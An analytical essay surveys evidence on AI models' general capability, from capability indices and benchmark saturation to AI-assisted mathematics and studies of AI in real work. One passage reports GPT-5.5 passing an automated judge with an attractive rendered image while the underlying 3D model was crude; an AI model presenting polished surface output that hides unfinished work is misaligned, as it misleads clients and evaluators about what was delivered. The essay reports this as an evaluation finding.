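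Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026 it put GPT-6 Astra at 167. The effect of that 17-point gain over GPT-5 on expected scores depends on the test. An older ARC-AGI set of visual puzzles and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. The formula gives GPT-5 expected scores of 72% on the ARC-AGI set and 59% on WeirdML, and gives Astra 99% and 85%.

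The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing of the scale, like that of IQ, depends on modelling assumptions. It also objects that the index measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which may differ from capability. Tuning a model to many benchmarks at once would raise its ECI just as broad ability would.

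### How closely the tests agree

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. (It gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.) The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If mathematical and coding ability had little to do with each other, the difference would probably be much larger.

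Epoch acknowledges that both figures are less reliable than they look. Some pairs of benchmarks shared only five models, and with so few, rank correlations between unrelated tests would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The models also span several years, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025 will outscore GPT-2 XL from 2019 on almost any test. Among pupils aged 5 to 15, height correlates with spelling for much the same reason, because older pupils tend to be taller and spell better. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a fairer test.

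Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the common factor directly, using principal component analysis. This finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the rest. The first component captured about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for the science questions in GPQA, so it looks like general capability. However, Epoch filled in many missing scores from the five models with the most similar results, which probably makes the benchmarks appear to agree more than they do.

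The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but weaker at video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Other researchers have analysed the same kind of data differently. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two studies from 2023, one of which found a single general factor in language models, while the other found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results and finds that tasks that are trivial for people but hard for models don't fit on a single scale of difficulty. It instead describes each test-taker by four abilities. So "about half" is a reasonable estimate of how much of the variation among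 models one factor explains, but that factor may be a poor way to compare models with people.

### A shared ability or shared targets

The traditional evidence for general intelligence in people is that those who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use the term for correlations between abilities, not for the number of abilities someone has. But developers choose what to train their models on, whereas nobody designs people to do well on a particular list of tests.

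Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but developers improve them all because customers want models that can do many things.

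A simple model of the contingent world shows why. Suppose each developer spends its budget evenly on many unrelated skills, so that

score of model i on test j = Bᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where B is the effect of the budget and e is everything specific to that model and test. If the e terms are independent and vary equally, the correlation between any two tests is

r = Var(B) / (Var(B) + Var(e))

If the budget effect has 2.7 times the variance of everything else, r is 0.73, the figure Epoch found, even though no skill in this model helps with any other. One would therefore expect a high correlation whether the gains came from broad ability or from rich companies tuning their models to everything at once.

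Experiments that train one skill and measure another can separate the explanations, and Spiesberger and colleagues tried this on a small scale. For commercial models, Epoch suggests testing whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow the general factor. But Epoch admits that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without seeing its training data.

Epoch treats the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Those models date from 2025 or earlier. A later version of Claude did much of the work on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but that doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic may have trained that version heavily on mathematics.

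If the contingent world is the real one, developers could keep raising scores across the board for as long as they could pay for the data and computing power that each improvement required. People whose work resembles a popular training target would hardly notice the difference, though it might matter a great deal to people with unusual jobs.

A single score can leave out how useful a model is in practice. The newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. After trying Astra, he concluded in *AI #197* that it was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he kept using the older Claude Opus 5.5 for most work. This is one reviewer's impression, but it is based on his own work instead of a benchmark.

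### New jobs for programmers

DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from the company Datacurve, tests whether programming skill carries over to new tasks. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified use repairs that programmers have already published, so the solutions may be in a model's training data. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve avoided this by writing DeepSWE's tasks from scratch and never submitting the solutions to the projects involved. The 113 long tasks cover 91 active open-source projects in five programming languages. For each task, a hand-written program checks what the finished software does, not how the agent built it. This should prevent the fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where some tests rejected correct work.

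The agents work in isolated containers without internet access, and all the current results use the same simple harness. Each model attempts every task four times, and its score is the share of attempts that pass. Running out of time counts as failure. Repeating the tasks reduces the effect of luck within each one, but the choice of tasks could still give a standard error of up to 4.7 points.

In the replication of MaxxBench, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each passed more than three-quarters of the original DeepSWE tasks. This would be good evidence that coding skill transfers to new projects if neither model had trained on those tasks. But MaxxBench rewrote the tasks and their reference solutions, so both were evidently available to outsiders by then. Since even a task written from scratch is no longer new once someone publishes it, the most informative DeepSWE scores come from models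 whose training ended before the benchmark came out.

DeepSWE's tasks are new, but they involve ordinary software and automatic checks, which developers also use to train coding agents. A high score is therefore better evidence that skill transfers from old programming tasks to new ones than that it transfers to other kinds of work.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on tasks further from their training data. Models must solve 80 programming problems in five "esoteric" languages, which hobbyists designed to be strange or difficult. The prompt includes documentation for the language. The easiest problems involve a single operation, such as adding two numbers, and the hardest require classic algorithms. A program earns credit only if it produces exactly the right output for all six test inputs.

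The best of the five models tested solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The table gives the best result in each esoteric language across all models and prompting methods. For comparison, about 685,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub are tagged Python.

| Language | What a program looks like | Tagged GitHub projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | eight commands that act on a memory tape | 2,028 | 6.2% |
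| Whitespace | spaces, tabs and line breaks only | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | instructions laid out on a grid | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | nested combinations of simple functions | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | the dialogue of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 got the highest score, 9 problems out of 80, when it could run its program and revise it up to five times. No model solved any problem above the easiest level in any of the five languages. Showing the models three worked examples added only 0.8 points on average. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote valid programs, but many of them carried out the wrong steps. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before the program could start.

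These models had solved the problems in Python but mostly couldn't solve them in an unfamiliar notation. A programmer who understands an algorithm should be able to do this, given the manual and enough time. The result is some of the clearest evidence that a model's coding ability depends on what it was trained on.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the failures to scarce training data, but their own figures fit that explanation only loosely. They group Befunge-98 with Brainfuck as relatively well represented, but Befunge-98 has fewer tagged projects than Whitespace and the highest score of any language tested. Shakespeare has the fewest projects and the third-highest score. A language's awkwardness seems to matter at least as much as its rarity. People who know Python also find Brainfuck hard, and many would need more than five runs to get a program working. The Python results show that the models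 know the algorithms, but they don't measure how well a human programmer would do under the same limits. A trial with programmers new to these languages would make the scores much easier to interpret.

The results are also getting old, since the newest models in the study came out in February and March 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, whose games are also deliberately unfamiliar, the best score in a minimal harness rose steeply in the six months after March. Today's models may do much better at esoteric languages, but that could be because companies have trained on them. Sharma and Chopra argue that no company has a commercial reason to train on languages that nobody uses. That was probably true before the benchmark existed, but a well-known test that every model fails could give them a reason.

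### Secret answers and saturated tests

Epoch keeps most of FrontierMath's problems and answers private. When its hardest level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, and then solved the last problem that no model had solved.

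Corrections can't explain most of that rise. Even if 42% of Tier 4 had been faulty, the same share as in FrontierMath as a whole, and the best model of July 2025 had solved every faulty problem without receiving credit, its true score would have been about 47%, still 50 percentage points below Astra's.

OpenAI commissioned the original FrontierMath problems, and Epoch said in January 2025 that the company had access to many of the questions and answers, even though they were kept from the public. That access makes a FrontierMath score somewhat weaker evidence of ability for an OpenAI model than for a competitor's, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The benchmark also grades only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a correct guess or an incomplete argument.

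Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated 14 months after its launch. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined how common this is. They took 60 text-based benchmarks and compared the scores of the best model and the fifth-best, s₁ and s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is near 1 when the top five models are too close to separate and near 0 when they are clearly different. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high saturation.

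That count depends heavily on how one calculates the standard error. Suppose the top model gets 90% on a test of 500 questions and the fifth gets 85%. With the usual formula, the difference is 2.4 standard errors and the index is 0.003. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, here about 22, so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. The same difference is now half a standard error, and the index rises to 0.77. When they tried the usual formula, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order but only 18% stayed in the same band, out of five, so their ranking is more dependable than the figure of 29.

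They also report that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, which follows partly from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 43% for those less than two years old to 55% for those over five years old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

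Akhtar and colleagues found similar levels of saturation in benchmarks with public and private test sets, and advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. This finding has attracted the most interest, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a large protective effect. If half of all private benchmarks saturate, the saturated share in a random sample of four has a standard error of 25 percentage points.

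A larger sample still wouldn't show whether the gains were broad. Models can saturate a private test, like a public one, either because they have mastered the subject or because developers trained them on close imitations of the test. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral for this reason. Secrecy, if it holds, does prevent models from recalling the test's own questions, and Astra's result on Tier 4 is hard to explain without a great deal of real mathematical skill.

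### Problems that nobody had solved

FrontierMath Erdős uses 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, so there were no answers to leak. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them (3%) within the benchmark's fixed budget and reportedly 5 (7%) across all attempts. Comparing these results with its 97.6% on Tier 4 is unfair to the model, because mathematicians could already solve the Tier 4 problems but had solved none of the 68 when the set was made.

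Even when a problem is listed as open, researchers have to check that it hasn't already been solved. Sharma and Chopra cite a study by Feng and colleagues (2026), who used Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures from a database of open Erdős problems. They dealt with 13, but 8 of these already had solutions in the literature that the database had missed, so finding them was useful but wasn't discovery.

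In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results in fields from geometry to logic. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group answers one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a claim that OpenAI considered significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received.

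Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one of the three contained a sign error that invalidated its argument and affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that the company revised 14 more because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the share with faults could be higher because specialists need months to check some of the arguments. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted said the release included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, but did not endorse the findings.

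OpenAI also released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Such a proof is very unlikely to contain a logical mistake, but people still have to check that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about.

The most striking result went through both checks. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the Lean language and its main mathematics library, certified the proof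 a day later. They ran its 17 million lines through several independent checkers and confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

The proof also confirms a claim in one of OpenAI's October manuscripts, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, there are none above 1/2, so the weaker claim must be true even if OpenAI's proof of it contains a mistake.

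It is less clear how much of the achievement was Claude's. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made technical advances beyond his own expertise. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether its rules allow an award. The mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof. A model that can help a specialist in this way is extremely capable, but the case does not show what it could do for someone who couldn't choose a promising approach.

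Results like these rule out recall of the answer and make it hard to argue that language models can only repeat familiar solutions, but they are much weaker evidence of broad ability. Mathematics is unusually suitable for reinforcement learning because proof checkers can grade huge numbers of attempts automatically. A model that proves theorems may still be poor at planning a building project, where nobody can grade attempts on that scale.

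Epoch gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that was superhuman at go and useless for anything else. Current models are only partly comparable, because OpenAI's manuscripts cover many branches of mathematics, and Claude also writes software and answers questions about law. But researchers have to test those tasks separately to find out whether skill at proofs makes a model better at them.

### The exchange in *Nature*

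Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about general intelligence from such evidence. Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in the same journal and made their case at greater length in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say Chen and colleagues rely largely on test performance, including success on the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation.

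Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that good test results are necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers increasingly train on them or on similar synthetic data. The Turing test is also easy to game. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed it by exploiting superficial cues and credulous judges. The paper cites medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing, but became unstable when the questions changed slightly. The first result suggests that the models were not using the information a doctor would need.

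They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learnt to pick out photographs that contained people, and could do so with photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. The experiment is a good analogy for held-out items in a familiar format, such as the unseen half of MuSR, where Spiesberger and colleagues found large gains from which they could infer little about other tasks.

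Part of this dispute is about evidence. Both sides could measure how much a model's performance falls when conditions change a little, and whether it expresses less confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The people's and models' final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the models tended to give confident verdicts while people became more cautious. Repeating the study with a newer model would show whether it does better. The economic evidence they cite, which includes a forecast that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, is less useful here because a forecast of small effects can't establish what models are able to do.

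The rest depends on how general intelligence is defined, including whether passing for human in conversation is enough or reliability is also required. The argument about internal processes also depends on the definition, at least in its strongest form, because if two systems behaved identically in every situation, no test of behaviour could show that only one of them was intelligent. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say they are defending the original meaning of AGI and cite Legg and Hutter's definition in support. But Legg and Hutter's formula depends only on the rewards an agent can expect across environments, not on how the agent works inside. It supports the demand for competence in many environments, but counts against the idea that the right behaviour could come from the wrong process.

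The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is relevant to the evidence but hardly affects the definitions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues already accept that models have solved open mathematical problems, but regard this as success on individual tasks. Solving a harder problem makes it less plausible that the models depend on close matches in their training data, but it does not show how a model would cope with missing information or a change of goals halfway through a job. Even if both sides agreed on how much performance falls in those conditions, they would still have to decide how large a fall is compatible with general intelligence, since people also do worse when conditions change.

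## Studies of AI in real work

A model's performance on proofs and puzzle games is weak evidence of whether it is useful in ordinary jobs. Studies of AI at work measure three things. Capability is whether a system can do a task alone to the standard an employer or client requires. Assistance is whether a person does the task faster or better with the system. Output is whether an organisation that adopts the system produces more of what its customers want.

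How well an AI system does tasks alone can understate or overstate how much it helps at work. A system that fails most tasks alone may still save an expert an hour a day by writing first drafts, while one that writes flawless code may add nothing to a firm's output if the firm's next product is waiting for a licence.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified counts a repair as correct if it passes automated tests, some of which are faulty. In a real project, maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed repair into the code. METR (2026) studied how often maintainers would merge repairs written by AI.

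Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which covered 95 of its 500 problems. Five models wrote the pull requests, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They did not know which fixes came from a model.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so some of their rejections must reflect taste or changing standards. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose repairs were accepted for 34% of the problems would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that pass the tests.

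The adjustment is imprecise because the 68% comes from only 47 human repairs and has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's intervals leave out. The adjusted score of the model in the example could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every repair that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 problems and found one where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found faulty tests far more often, though it looked at problems that models tended to fail. If the tests reject good repairs more often than METR assumed, the gap is somewhat smaller.

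Some of the rejected repairs did not fix the fault or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. The share of repairs that maintainers accepted hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many attempts went from failing the tests to having only stylistic faults. That is progress, although a project would still have rejected the code.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and revise the work. It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rate was widening. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that led the field at release. The test scores of 2024 and 2025 overstated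 how much finished work the models could deliver, but they may have tracked the rate of improvement fairly well.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that covers a much wider range of work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, including animation, architecture, sound editing and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard.

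| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), which puts Claude Opus 5.5 second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. The standard error of Fable 5.2's score is about 3 points, so its lead is not luck. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, says the top score doubles every three months. Welingelichte Kringen points out that this pace can't last because the score can't exceed 100%.

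This is some of the best evidence that recent gains extend to useful work. Scale Labs keeps 230 of the projects private, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them. A developer could still train a model on similar jobs, but that training would also benefit people who need a logo or a sales report.

Changes in the test conditions probably account for part of the rise. At launch, an agent could spend up to $30 on a project. For the July results, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Each agent could work for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised the work until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out. The Center found that this loop improved results but did not publish by how much. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in much the same set-up, about half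 of Fable 5's score, so the model clearly matters too.

The judging may also be less reliable than it appears. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but the early agents failed almost everything. If two evaluators each rejected a random 97% of the work, they would agree about 94% of the time. The reported rate is thus weak evidence that evaluators agree on borderline work. Such work matters much more now that the best model passes two projects in five.

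Replacing the human evaluators with a model inflated the pass rates of newer systems. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on four older systems. On newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are poor at operating 3D software.

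The index's results also fit badly with the idea of a time horizon, because success did not fall as projects took people longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

### Office tasks with and without the context

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave a much more favourable picture than the Remote Labor Index. It tested models on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, using material supplied by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The researchers concluded that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of their work. In the same month, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index was failing 97.5% of its projects.

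The difference comes partly from the kind of work. A typical GDPval task might end in a memo or a spreadsheet, whereas a freelance architecture project might require a floor plan, a 3D model and several pictures that show the same room. Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of the early failures and incomplete work in 35.7%. Problems with file formats or consistency between files were also common. A model that writes well can avoid most of these problems in a memo.

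GDPval also puts everything the model needs in the prompt. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that SemiAnalysis, the firm behind GDPx, considers this unrealistic because finding the relevant facts is a large part of most jobs. It also reports that human experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a subset of tasks. A model can therefore come close to matching professionals in such comparisons partly because the judges often disagree about which work is better.

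*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, or about 19 per field. One finance task places the model in a mock purchase of a snack company for $880 million, with about 2,000 files to search. Nearly every model scored 0% in both finance and law. If a model fails 19 tasks, its true success rate on such work could still be as high as about 15%, so a score of 0% shows only that the model seldom succeeds. SemiAnalysis also picked fields where it expects advanced AI to be most valuable and tasks hard enough to separate the best models. The best model's score of 12%, like GDPval's result, is not an estimate of the share of all office work that AI can do.

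The newest GDPval results come mainly from OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on GDPval v2, an internal test with longer assignments. In an outside test, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol on its own adaptation of GDPval. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task compared with Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too early. Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, but that lead did not extend to these office tasks.

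### Unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, then asked one of each paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model usage, GPU time and web access.

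Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the AI agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. However, the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both submissions, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Part of the explanation is in the logs. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it chose one after five hours. The other agent tested several signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that none worked well and concluded that no such signal existed. The agents' own review tool never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished with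 more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding harness and found similar faults. Sol did find a real dataset to work with, whereas Opus had relied mainly on artificial ones. Sol also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way from Opus, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. The paper discloses that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The lack of a human comparison is probably a more serious problem. The original authors had worked on their papers for months, and a good researcher with only six days might also have produced something they would reject. The experiment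 is therefore better evidence of the agents' particular weaknesses, such as giving up on ideas too soon, than of how far they are behind researchers.

These weaknesses are compatible with newer models' success in mathematics, where software can check a proof. When an experiment gives a disappointing result, an agent has no such way to check whether the idea was wrong or the dataset was too small.

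### Trials with and without AI

Researchers can measure how much AI helps people by randomly deciding who may use it, or for which tasks. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (METR, 2026). The developers had expected to save time. *METR’s developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that they also thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

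That trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original group, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
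| 47 new developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the estimates show that the original developers went from losing time with AI to saving it. If the two estimates were independent, chance alone would produce a change that large only about 2% of the time. However, METR considers the new data very weak evidence of how much AI helps. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and others declined to take part.

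Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them and halves the time for the other three, so it would save 15 of the 100 hours. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the estimated saving is zero.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to give up AI for half their tasks. Some developers couldn't say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while an agent ran. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, gives an overall saving of 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% in different contexts, but it can't include tasks that developers never submitted.

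Asking people directly is easier but less reliable. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people separately how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The two can differ because people may use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. METR warns that respondents have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately, and participants in its first trial made this kind of error.

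A trial by Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helped 153 novices with physical work in a biology laboratory. Of those who had AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who worked without AI. That is four people against five if the groups were about equal in size. Because so few people finished, the 95% interval is wide, running from about 9 points in favour of working without AI to 6 points in favour of working with it. The trial therefore gives no sign that AI helped people complete the sequence, but it can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. It also can't show how much today's models would help a novice.

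### More code in one company

Even if AI helps individuals, their organisation may not produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

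Some of that increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, while allowing for anything that affected everyone in a given month:

log yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β₁Aᵢₜ + β₂ log(1 + Uᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + εᵢₜ

Here y is the number of pull requests that developer i submitted in month t. α is the developer's usual level, and δ covers company-wide influences that month. A is 1 if the developer was using AI and 0 otherwise, U is the number of lines AI had written for that developer by the end of the previous month, and ε is noise. At the usage levels of April 2026, the two β terms add up to 0.38. Since e^0.38 is about 1.46, AI raised output by about 46% on this estimate.

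The rest of the 2.09-fold rise falls under δ, the company-wide trend, which may include some effects of AI. If a better model helped most developers in the same month, the equation would count part of that help in δ. On the other hand, developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, and some may have used it more because they already had more code to write. Two methods that compared adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. These averages cover the whole period after adoption, when the effect was still growing, so they should be lower than the estimate for April 2026.

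The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet management's target for the number of pull requests simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. He and colleagues did not measure the value of the added code, so it is unclear whether the extra features mattered to customers.

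The company let its developers use AI without spending limits. Between July 2025 and April 2026, average monthly spending per developer on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856. The researchers consider their results closer to an upper bound than to what a typical firm should expect.

### Review and other bottlenecks

At the same company, faster coding created more review work. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%.

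Reverts, in which programmers undo an earlier change, did not rise as a share of all changes. This is some evidence that quality did not collapse, but reverts don't capture faults that take months to appear or code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

Light review is common in open-source projects too. *On Autopilot?* reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The share with human review stayed at about 80% for pull requests without traces of AI, and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors accounted for most of the gap.

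If a firm keeps its review standards, limited review time can hide a real gain in capability. For example, a team might write 10 changes a week and have time to review 12. If AI doubles the number it can write to 20, the team can still review and release only 12. Its output rises by 20%, even though its capacity to write code has risen by 100%.

The same thing happens when the stages follow one another. If coding takes a share s of the time needed for a release and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

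G = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

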